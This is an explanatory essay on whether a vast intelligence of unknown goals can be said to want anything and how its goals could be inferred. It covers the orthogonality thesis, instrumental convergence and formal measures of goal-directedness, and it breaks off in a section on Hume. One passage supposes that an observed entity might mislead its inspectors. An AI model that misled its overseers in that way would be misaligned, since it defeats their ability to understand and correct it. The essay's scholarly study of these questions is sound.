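# What a vast intelligence of unknown goals would want, and how far this can be inferred

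## The question and the concepts it needs

The question of what a vast intelligence would want belongs to philosophy, decision theory and artificial intelligence research. The intelligence may be artificial or alien. The question is hard because the intelligence can compute far more than humans can and nobody knows its goals. Researchers ask whether such an entity would have goals at all, which goals it could have, and how much an outsider could infer about them. Much of the literature was written with advanced AI in mind, but most of the reasoning would apply equally to a machine that no human built.

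A hypothetical case will keep the reasoning concrete. Explorers land on a distant moon and find a machine the size of a mountain range, already running. It draws energy from starlight and from hot rock underground. It takes in signals through what look like antennas and does an enormous amount of computation. Every few days it builds a new structure on the plain. Its makers left no inscription or other trace of themselves. What does the machine want?

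Large-scale computation, intelligence and having goals are separate concepts. A system could compute on that scale without being very intelligent, and a very intelligent system could have no goals.

### Processing, intelligence and goals

An information processor is a physical system that takes in signals, transforms them and produces outputs. Many such systems have no apparent purpose. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Stephen Wolfram holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computation as sophisticated as any other system's. He therefore considers the swirling patterns in a planet's atmosphere to be on a par with a human brain, and is willing to call the weather an alien intelligence, though he grants that there is no obvious way to attribute purposes or intentions to it.

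His principle is contestable, and he himself bases it on accumulating evidence. But even someone who rejects the principle can use the concession that a great deal of computation can go on where nobody can point to a goal. His use of the word "intelligence" is less useful here because it puts a storm and a chess champion on the same level. Most writers use the word more narrowly, as Bostrom (2012) does in *The Superintelligent Will*, where it means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. In that sense, a storm processes a lot of information but has little or no intelligence.

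Having goals is also distinct from having broad ability. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, had an easily stated goal but could do nothing except play chess. It is at least conceivable that another system could have great ability and no goals. Finding out whether a particular machine has goals therefore requires separate tests.

Five terms recur in arguments about motives. The examples all suppose things about the machine on the moon.

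- A *policy* is a rule that says what a system does in each situation it can meet. Example: when dust covers a collector, clean it; otherwise keep building.
- A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes, and an expected-utility maximiser chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Example: if a finished tower counts 10, half a tower 4 and bare ground 0, the machine prefers an even chance of a finished tower or bare ground (average 5) to a certain half tower.
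- A *reward function* attaches a number to each state or action, and the model treats the agent as maximising the sum of those numbers over time. Example: one point for every block laid.
- A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Example: calculating more and more digits of pi.
- An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. Example: gathering energy to run the computers that calculate the digits.

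Every system, even a storm, has a policy in this sense, because a policy only describes what a system does. The other four terms are used to explain that behavior. The explorers can see how the machine behaves only in the situations that arise while they are there, so they have to infer the rest of its policy.

### A measure of intelligence that takes the goal as given

The mathematics of the best-known formal definition of intelligence suggests that even if the explorers could establish that the machine was extremely intelligent, they would still know nothing about what it wants.

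In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) set out to define intelligence for any system, such as a person, a dog, a chess program or a machine of unfamiliar design. In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good learner notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

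The agent's universal intelligence is its performance over all such environments, weighted and added up:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent. Formally it takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action, so it is a policy as defined above.
- $\mu$ is one environment. It gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history so far.
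- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight. Each extra bit of program halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.
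- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the resulting score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The resulting ranking is roughly what one would hope for. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores very low, because it gets almost no reward outside chess, and a crude learner that only tabulates which actions have brought reward scores higher than it does. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and the evidence so far, then picks the action with the highest expected reward.

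The measure has known weaknesses. We can approximate $K$ but not compute it, and the ranking of agents can change with the choice of reference computer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) favors linking intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

For the question of motives, though, the choice of weights hardly matters. Goals enter the formula only through $\mu$. Legg and Hutter say that the environment implicitly defines the goal, because it determines when rewards arrive. Suppose the payout in the coin game is reversed, so that a wrong guess wins the coins. With fair coins, the best policy is now to guess none or two, since either guess is wrong three times in four. This new environment is about as simple as the original, and an agent with a very high score will do well in both. A high score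 is therefore evidence that a system can learn to get whatever is rewarded, but it is no evidence about what rewards the machine on the moon, which has no reward channel that the explorers control.

A low score would mislead them too. If the machine cares only about the digits of pi, it may ignore their coins and earn nothing, however able it is. They also couldn't tell from the score how the machine works inside. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large look-up table, with a stored answer for every history, would rank as high as an ingenious planner, and they say they don't care. That is a reasonable attitude for someone who wants a powerful tool.

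They also concede that the framework simplifies reward. Strictly speaking, reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in humans it happens internally, like the pain of touching something hot. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. For convenience, they treat that system as part of the environment. This does no harm when ranking learners, but it hides the goal system, which is what the explorers are looking for.

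Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposes a different measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*, but it doesn't avoid this problem, because calculating it requires knowing how the agent ranks the possible outcomes. The measure is the share of those outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. The smaller the share, the more impressive the feat. Suppose that the plain could end up in a thousand arrangements and the machine brings about one of them. If the machine ranks that arrangement first, it has hit a target of one in a thousand. If the machine ranks it last, all thousand are at least as good, and the machine has achieved nothing.

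### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky argues in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, that people can foresee some things about a mind much greater than their own. He imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to guess the next move can only pick whatever looks best to him, so he would guess the same move for either man. But in believing that Kasparov is the stronger player, he is predicting that the game will end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through a strange city cannot predict a single turn but can confidently predict that they will arrive.

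Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, shows that these are two separate predictions. Suppose that at every turn an onlooker writes down the probability he gives to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. His expectations of the two players are identical at each move, yet he expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he should suspect that the move is better than he realized, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. He can expect the same moves but different outcomes because he cannot work out where all the sequences of moves lead.

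All of this depends on one piece of knowledge. The passenger can predict the arrival because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, and also that the friend plans well and knows the city. Take away the first item and the other two are of little use. There is a form of chess in which the winner is the first player to lose all his pieces. An onlooker who does not know whether a brilliant player is playing ordinary chess or the losing kind cannot say whether the pieces will be hoarded or thrown away, and the player's brilliance does not help him. Written out, the prediction is

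$$P(\text{outcome}) = \sum_{g} P(g)\,P(\text{outcome} \mid g)$$

where $g$ runs over the goals that the entity might have. Greater skill sharpens the second factor, since for any given goal it concentrates probability on the outcomes that serve that goal. It does nothing for the first. The prediction can still come out firm if many different goals lead through the same intermediate results, and a good part of what anyone can hope to infer about the machine on the moon depends on how often that happens.

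### Routes to a motive

Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. He still thinks it is possible to predict something about an intelligent agent's motives, and he lists three ways to do so.

Bostrom considers three ways to predict what an agent would want. The first is through its design. If the agent's makers were competent enough to give it the goal they intended, which is a demanding condition, then anyone who knows what they intended knows the agent's goal, possibly before the agent exists. The second is through inheritance. A digital mind copied closely from a human brain might keep the human's motives, even after later enhancement, though Bostrom cautions that the copying or the enhancement could corrupt them. The third is through convergent instrumental reasons, which agents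 with very different final goals share for pursuing some of the same instrumental goals. Unlike the other two, this method requires almost no knowledge of where the agent came from. Bostrom thinks it becomes more useful as the agent becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the reasons that apply to it. However, an observer may foresee that an agent will pursue certain means without foreseeing how, since a superintelligence could find methods that no human has thought of.

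The explorers on the moon cannot yet use the first two routes, because they know nothing about the makers and have no original to compare the machine with. But Bostrom speaks of "at least" three directions, and the explorers have two more sources of evidence.

Observers can watch what the machine does. According to Arbital, if the consequences of an agent's past actions can be described compactly, an observer might infer that those consequences are a goal and expect more of the same. For example, if every structure on the plain turns out to be a radio dish aimed at the same star, observers might expect more dishes aimed at that star, even if they can't guess where the next one will stand.

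They can also inspect the entity's internal workings. The same entry describes a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer could recognise the cables as a good way to carry electrical power without any idea of what the power is for. This suggests that inspection will tend to reveal instrumental goals before final ones, and observers may remain surer of the instrumental goals for a long time. Behaviour can also leave the final goal uncertain, since the dishes may be a means to something else. An entity that knows it is being observed may have reasons to mislead, which could make both inspection and behaviour less reliable as evidence.

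### What "no presumption" means

Reasoning about the machine without presumption means treating no goal as more likely than another before any evidence comes in. Giving every goal the same probability is a further step, and people who treat the two as the same rely on assumptions they have not defended.

Suppose the machine wants either towers, paperclips or digits of pi. If the explorers treat these three possibilities as equally likely, each has a probability of one third. But they could just as well sort the possibilities into making objects and doing calculations. If they treat those two categories as equally likely, the probability that the machine wants digits of pi is one half. Nothing they know favours one way of sorting over the other.

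In *Ignorance and indifference*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2008) concludes from puzzles of this kind that complete ignorance cannot be represented by a probability distribution. He argues that a completely ignorant person gives the same degree of belief to an open possibility as to each of the narrower possibilities that make it up. "Towers or paperclips" gets the same degree as "towers" and the same as "paperclips". Probabilities cannot behave this way, because the probability that one or the other of two exclusive goals is the true one is the sum of their separate probabilities. If all three probabilities equal $x$, then $x = x + x$, so $x$ is zero. The digits, which have an equal claim, would also get zero, and the total would be zero when it has to be one.

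Norton's view is open to dispute here, because logic alone guarantees that "towers or paperclips" is at least as likely as "towers", and it seems odd for an ignorant person to reject that ordering. A milder view keeps the orderings that logic guarantees and adds nothing to them. On either view, the explorers have no numerical probability for the claim that the machine wants towers.

Infinitely many possible goals cannot all be given equal probabilities, which is the same problem that forced Legg and Hutter to weight their environments. We could use their solution and weight goals by simplicity. A goal that takes ten fewer bits to write down would then start out 1,024 times as probable. This weighting may be sensible, but it needs an argument because it makes a substantial assumption about what minds are like.

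Anyone who hopes to learn from the machine's behavior still has to assume that its goals are somewhat stable over time. If its goal could change at random at any moment, with every sequence of goals equally likely, then a thousand radio dishes would give the explorers no reason to expect another. Assuming some stability is a much weaker assumption than a guess about what the goals are.

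## When an information processor counts as having goals

Before asking what the machine on the moon wants, the explorers need to know whether it wants anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of what it means to have goals. He distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. Taking the physical stance means working from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will do what its makers built it to do, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside it. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and desire, and expecting it to act accordingly. For Dennett, a system has goals if the intentional stance is the most useful of the three for predicting its behaviour.

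*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based and mechanical descriptions of several systems. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can pick strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

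Other philosophers think that goals have to be real states inside the system. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this view representationalism and contrast it with interpretationism, a family of views that includes Dennett's. A representationalist holds that a machine wants a tower only if some state inside it represents the tower and helps cause the machine's behaviour in the right way. If the answers stored in Legg and Hutter's giant look-up table reliably produced towers, an interpretationist could say that the table wants towers. A representationalist would deny it, because nothing in the table represents a tower and steers the behaviour towards one.

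Representationalism fits the ordinary idea that desires cause actions, but it may be too strict. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) cite research on mice whose brains tracked their progress through a task, and conclude that a mouse need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it. Interpretationism is practical because the explorers can apply it without opening the machine. But "predicts better" is vague, and several researchers have tried to make it exact.

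### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" is something that chooses outputs in order to achieve a goal. An observer starts by giving the two descriptions equal probability, watches the system, and updates:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

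Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over all the mechanical rules. The posterior odds, the odds after seeing the evidence, are therefore $M_g$ to $M_d$.

The test case was a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. That makes 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. An agent could have one of four goals, one for each balloon, and could make mistakes.

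When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the negative logarithm of the probability was 11.31 for the agent description and 18.16 for the device description. The difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. On another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The odds for an agent were still nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reaction rule would rarely get there. The calculation classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device, and did the same for one that followed the walls, although a human onlooker might well say that it wanted to avoid them. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps got a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although neither description suited it, because the calculation allows only two categories.

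In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned aside and went to another. If the observer allowed for changes of goal, the agent description did much better than the device description (30.30 against 64.49, where lower is better). If the observer assumed a single fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.14 and the device description did better. Whether the same movements count as purposeful or mechanical therefore depends on whether the observer assumes that goals can change.

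Computing power matters too. An observer with unlimited computing power, who weights rules only by their length, can rewrite any agent as a device by writing a program that contains a planner and a goal. This lengthens the description by at most the length of the planner, so the odds in favour of an agent can never rise above a fixed limit, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest preventing this by also penalising rules that take a long time to run. They acknowledge that their definition is relative to an observer. That suits the explorers, who have far less computing power than the machine and need whichever description they can use.

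### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that a rock the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident. They worry that the method of Orseau and colleagues could classify the rock as an agent, because that method considers only what a system actually does. They also object that in very simple settings, such as a single choice between two actions, every policy can be described so briefly that describing it by a goal is no shorter.

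One proposal is that a system is an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the test with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

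$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and going left gets it with probability 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. The two numbers swap. If the mouse starts going left, its earlier choice depended on where the cheese was.

A further experiment separates final goals from instrumental ones. The experimenter arranges things so that where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means. The explorers could run a similar test by preventing the radio dishes from receiving anything. If the machine then stops controlling where they point, pointing them was not its final goal.

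A negative result would be harder to interpret. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a policy to earn more reward. The training process adapts, but the finished policy usually does not. If the machine on the moon fails to adapt, it may have no goals, it may not have noticed the change, or it may be carrying out the fixed plans of makers who had goals.

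Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents and their goals correctly, but the proof assumes that agents always respond optimally to each change and that experimenters can make any change they need. We could not safely make either assumption about a machine the size of a mountain range. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition as an account of "functional" agency, which concerns what a system does and leaves open whether it experiences anything.

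### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the adaptation test gives only a yes or a no, when goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. They also show that the test's result can depend on how the modeller draws the causal diagram. The same mouse counts as an agent if the diagram has separate variables for the rules that govern its parts, but not if the modeller leaves those variables out.

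Their alternative is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that one can predict it well by supposing that it optimises that function. To make this a measure, they have to say what someone optimising a utility function would do, and agents differ in competence. So for each level of expected utility that is attainable, they take the most random policy that reaches it (entropy is a measure of randomness). This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond how well it does. The score is

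$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid I_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

- $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over what it really does.
- $U$ is the utility function under test.
- $\Pi_U$ is the set of most-random policies, one or more for each attainable level of expected utility.
- $D$ is a decision, $I_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $n_D$ is the number of options.
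- The first logarithm measures how well the hypothesis predicts the decision, and the second measures how well blind guessing does.

In the running example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right with equal probability and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time.

1. Choose a utility function to test. Here, getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.
2. Choose a starting value for a "rationality parameter" $\beta$, which controls how strongly the predicted policy favours better actions. At $\beta = 0$ the predicted mouse moves at random.
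3. Calculate the value of each action, working backwards from the last decision if there are several, and give each action a probability that rises with $\beta$ times its value. With a single decision, the probability is proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{value}}$.
4. Compare the two mice. The real one averages $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ in utility, and the random one averages 0. The real mouse does better, so raise $\beta$.
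5. Repeat until the averages match. This happens at $\beta = \log 2 \approx 0.69$, where the predicted mouse also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.
6. Subtract the score for blind guessing. The average log-probability is −0.50 for the prediction and −0.69 for a coin flip, so MEG is 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, while one that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the first two score the same, since running away is no more accidental than seeking the cheese, though they note that the score for running away could be given a minus sign.

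When the utility function is unknown, a neural network can stand in for it, and the algorithm adjusts the network and $\beta$ together to find the best fit. The search can miss the best function, so its result is a lower bound. In an experiment on a small grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four and measured policies that were optimal for each version. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score from the search stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies always headed for the nearest part of the target, and a narrower goal than the real one explained that behavior well.

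They also prove that if a system can affect its target only through some intermediate state, it is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the target. The explorers could therefore see that the machine was pursuing something before its plans were complete. However, they could not tell from a high score for building dishes whether the dishes were an end or a means.

MEG has serious practical limits. An observer must be able to run different policies in the same environment, and the calculation may be intractable in complicated settings. The score also depends heavily on which variables are chosen. If the machine is calculating digits of pi and the explorers only measure towers, the score could be misleadingly low. It can also be too high, because with enough freedom in choosing the utility function, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions.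 The most ambitious argument that powerful systems must have goals has the same problem.

### Whether capable systems must maximise expected utility

According to that argument, the explorers could skip the tests, because any sufficiently capable system will behave as an expected-utility maximiser. Its supporters start from what they call coherence theorems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes these as results in decision theory that connect certain axioms about preferences with maximising expected utility. Supporters usually argue that a capable system should obey the axioms because a system that breaks them can lose resources and get nothing in return.

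The standard illustration is a money pump. Suppose the machine prefers towers to dishes, dishes to domes, and domes to towers. It has a tower, and it gives a trader the tower and one unit of energy for a dome. It then trades the dome and another unit for a dish, and the dish and a third unit for a tower. The machine now has the tower it started with and three fewer units of energy. The argument is that a capable system would have removed such a flaw from its preferences.

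The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that the theorems show only that a utility function can represent preferences that satisfy the axioms. They do not show that an agent who violates an axiom must end up with something it considers worse than what it could have had. His main target is completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

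Suppose the machine prefers a tower with a good roof to a plain tower, but has no preference between either tower and a dish. This is a gap in its preferences rather than exact indifference, because if it were indifferent between the plain tower and the dish, it would prefer the roofed tower to the dish. A trader might get it to swap the roofed tower for the dish, and then the dish for the plain tower, leaving it with a worse tower than it started with. Thornley answers that the machine can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. It may still take the dish, but it will then refuse the plain tower because it gave up the roofed one, so it can't be led into the loss even though the gap in its preferences remains.

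An outsider who sees only these choices can still fit a utility function to them, one that ranks the dish at least as high as the roofed tower. But the machine could equally have kept the roofed tower at the start, so the outsider could not have known the utility function in advance or used it to predict what the machine did.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales examines the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and will therefore act as if maximising expected utility. He concludes that the argument fails, although he thinks that seeing how it fails helps in deciding how to model such systems. One difficulty is that a money pump needs someone to offer the trades. If nobody trades with the machine on the moon, its circular preferences may do it no harm. But the machine could also waste energy without a trading partner, by pulling down a tower to build a dome, replacing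 the dome with a dish, and then rebuilding the tower. A system that wasted much of its energy this way would probably achieve less than one that did not. That is a reason to expect capable systems to avoid the worst inconsistencies, but it does not prove that they maximise anything.

A deeper problem is that, if any utility function is allowed, the claim that the machine maximises expected utility is true whatever the machine does and predicts nothing. The machine perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to its exact history and 0 to every other, and a rock does the same for its own history. Even the machine that goes round in circles, losing energy each time, maximises a utility function that favours going round in circles. If the utility function has to be about something simpler, such as towers or energy, the claim does predict something, but money pumps cannot show that it is true.

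Any useful measure of goals therefore has to rule out contrived utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues do this by choosing variables that exclude the system's own actions, and mention penalising complicated functions as an alternative. Xu and Rivera use sparse reward functions, which attach a significant reward to only some of the states or transitions in an environment. They compare how likely a policy is to arise as a near-optimal way to earn such rewards with how likely it is to arise from a less goal-directed method, such as picking a policy at random. In small artificial environments with ten states, the best single clue to a policy's score was whether it stayed put. Policies that scored as more goal-directed stayed put less and tended to reach states with more onward moves. These are toy cases, but they show that calling a policy goal-directed can be a substantive claim, one that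 is false of some policies.

### Great intelligence without wants

If coherence does not force a capable system to have goals, a system may be capable without having any. Wolfram's weather, which computes without any obvious purpose, also fails the adaptation test, since a storm does not change course according to how its winds will affect the houses below. The more interesting cases are proposed systems that would be highly intelligent but would not pursue goals of their own in the world.

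The engineer K. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), describes advanced AI as a collection of services. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others might improve the services. Together they could match or exceed human ability in every field. Each would do a limited task on request, using limited time and resources, and none would need a plan for the whole world. A service that searches very hard for the best circuit could be goal-directed within its task, but Drexler denies that high general capability requires a single agent with long-term aims.

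In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that is non-agentic by design. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain the data with an inference engine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. The system would try to explain the world but would not act in it to bring about an outcome.

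Although these designs and arguments do not prove that anyone could build such a system at the highest levels of ability, they make it hard to claim that intelligence in itself implies wanting something. Answering the question "which action would produce the most towers?" well requires knowledge of towers and planning, but no preference for towers to exist.

Makers may add goals to an information processor because agents are useful. MacDermott and colleagues remark that people who want more useful AI systems are inclined to make them more agentic. It can take little to do this with a language model, which is a program trained to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe systems in which a language model has access to a code editor, a web browser and files. The model breaks a large task into smaller ones, writes code, runs tests and tries again when something fails. The text predictor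 is then part of a system that can finish projects.

This reply is about what makers are likely to do, so it does not rule out intelligence without wants. It is also weaker when an entity's makers are unknown and may have had no use for agents. The machine on the moon builds things, so the explorers cannot regard it as something that only answers questions. But it could still be a service working through orders from customers who are long gone.

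### Whether goal-directedness is an objective property

So far, whether a system counts as having goals has depended on the observer's assumptions, the causal diagram or the variables. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a measurement shows how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has independently of the model.

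One of their weaker arguments concerns a mouse in a grid with no cheese. They argue that random wandering there is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. That is correct, but MEG gives every behaviour in that grid a score of zero. This seems right, because nothing the mouse does there could be evidence of whether it is pursuing cheese.

Their argument about granularity is harder to dismiss. A mouse may want cheese, this piece of cheese, cheese right now, or to stop being hungry. One can add a condition to almost any description of a goal and get a slightly different goal that fits the same behaviour. The explorers would be similarly unsure whether the machine wants radio dishes, dishes aimed at one star, or dishes aimed at that star before a certain date. But much of this uncertainty is about which goal a system has, rather than whether it has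 one. The explorers could be confident that the machine wanted something involving dishes without knowing the details.

They also point out that the usual models contain only one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The rival may be reasoning about the other mouse in turn. These calculations quickly become too large to carry out, and the explorers would face them if the machine reacted to their presence. Examining the machine's internals may not reveal its goals either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers could not identify a network's task from its weights.

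Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no observer can measure goals without first choosing a model, but this does not make the results arbitrary. Two observers who agree on the variables, the environment and the permitted utility functions will calculate the same MEG. If they disagree about the variables, they can test whose model better predicts the machine's future behaviour. For an interpretationist, having goals means no more than being predictable in this way. A representationalist will want more, and Rajcic and Søgaard's criticisms apply most strongly to using a behavioural score as proof of a hidden internal state. They accept that the measures can be useful tools when the assumptions are explicit.

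### Language models as a test case

A separate problem is telling whether a system failed to reach a goal because it lacked the ability or because it did not fully try. Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the method first estimates a model's capabilities in controlled environments, then calculates the best that a system with those capabilities could do. The gap between that and the model's actual performance indicates how far it fails to use its capabilities. For example, suppose a model can measure blocks accurately when that is its only task, and can stack them when it knows their heights. If it then builds a poor tower because it guessed the heights without measuring, lack of ability is not a good explanation.

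"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested how fully models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic used their abilities toward a given goal. The tasks required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans. Goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from task performance. Prompts meant to motivate the models had only a moderate effect, and most models did not make full use of their abilities. These models are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how goal-directed current ones are, but the distinction between goal-directedness and performance still holds. The method measures only pursuit of a goal the experimenters chose, so a machine that ignored the assigned task would look undirected even if it was working hard on something else.

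Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether language models have goals of their own. They find strong evidence that the models have internal representations of the world, but desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they regard it as an open question whether the models have these. The ability of coding agents to carry out long plans is evidence that the models do. But users supply the goals, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute a single aim to the model.

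Goldstein and Levinstein offer two possible explanations for this instability. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own desires, so that the one playing chess has no interest in the poetry that another wrote yesterday. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may produce all the different behaviour. Both explanations fit what users see, but they would lead to different predictions about what the model will do in a new setting, so Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how stable the models' behaviour is when the prompts change.

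They expect the question to become easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can examine every internal state of a language model but have limited evidence from its behaviour. The explorers, by contrast, can watch the machine for as long as they like but have not yet found a way to look inside it.

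## Whether high intelligence restricts which goals are possible

Suppose the explorers conclude from the tests that the machine on the moon pursues goals, and from its engineering that it is far more intelligent than they are. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that they can't use its intelligence to rule out a goal such as piling up towers just to have them, even if one of the explorers thinks nothing so clever would spend its existence that way.

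### The thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". For example, a mind far more intelligent than any human could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal must also be connected to a system's decisions to count as that system's goal, and this connection takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. An agent that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

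Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and says the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself (roughly, a truth that this version could not prove). That goal is mathematically incompatible with some changes in intelligence. Armstrong therefore excludes every goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent needs twenty years to check. His narrower thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

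All of this concerns what is possible, and something possible can still be very unlikely. Bostrom notes in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal may be logically possible without being easy to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending only the claim about possibility and then arguing as if hostile AI were likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) avoids this by stating the thesis as the claim that being very capable does not guarantee that a system has any particular final goal, such as human welfare, the moral good or an aversion to power.

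### Beliefs, desires and goal-neutral planners

The oldest support for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. If the machine believes there are 400 towers on the plain and there are only 399, it is mistaken and should change its belief, but if it wants 400, the missing tower is a reason to build one more and doesn't make the goal mistaken. Learning can change the machine's instrumental goals, but for a follower of Hume, no discovery could show that its final goal was an error.

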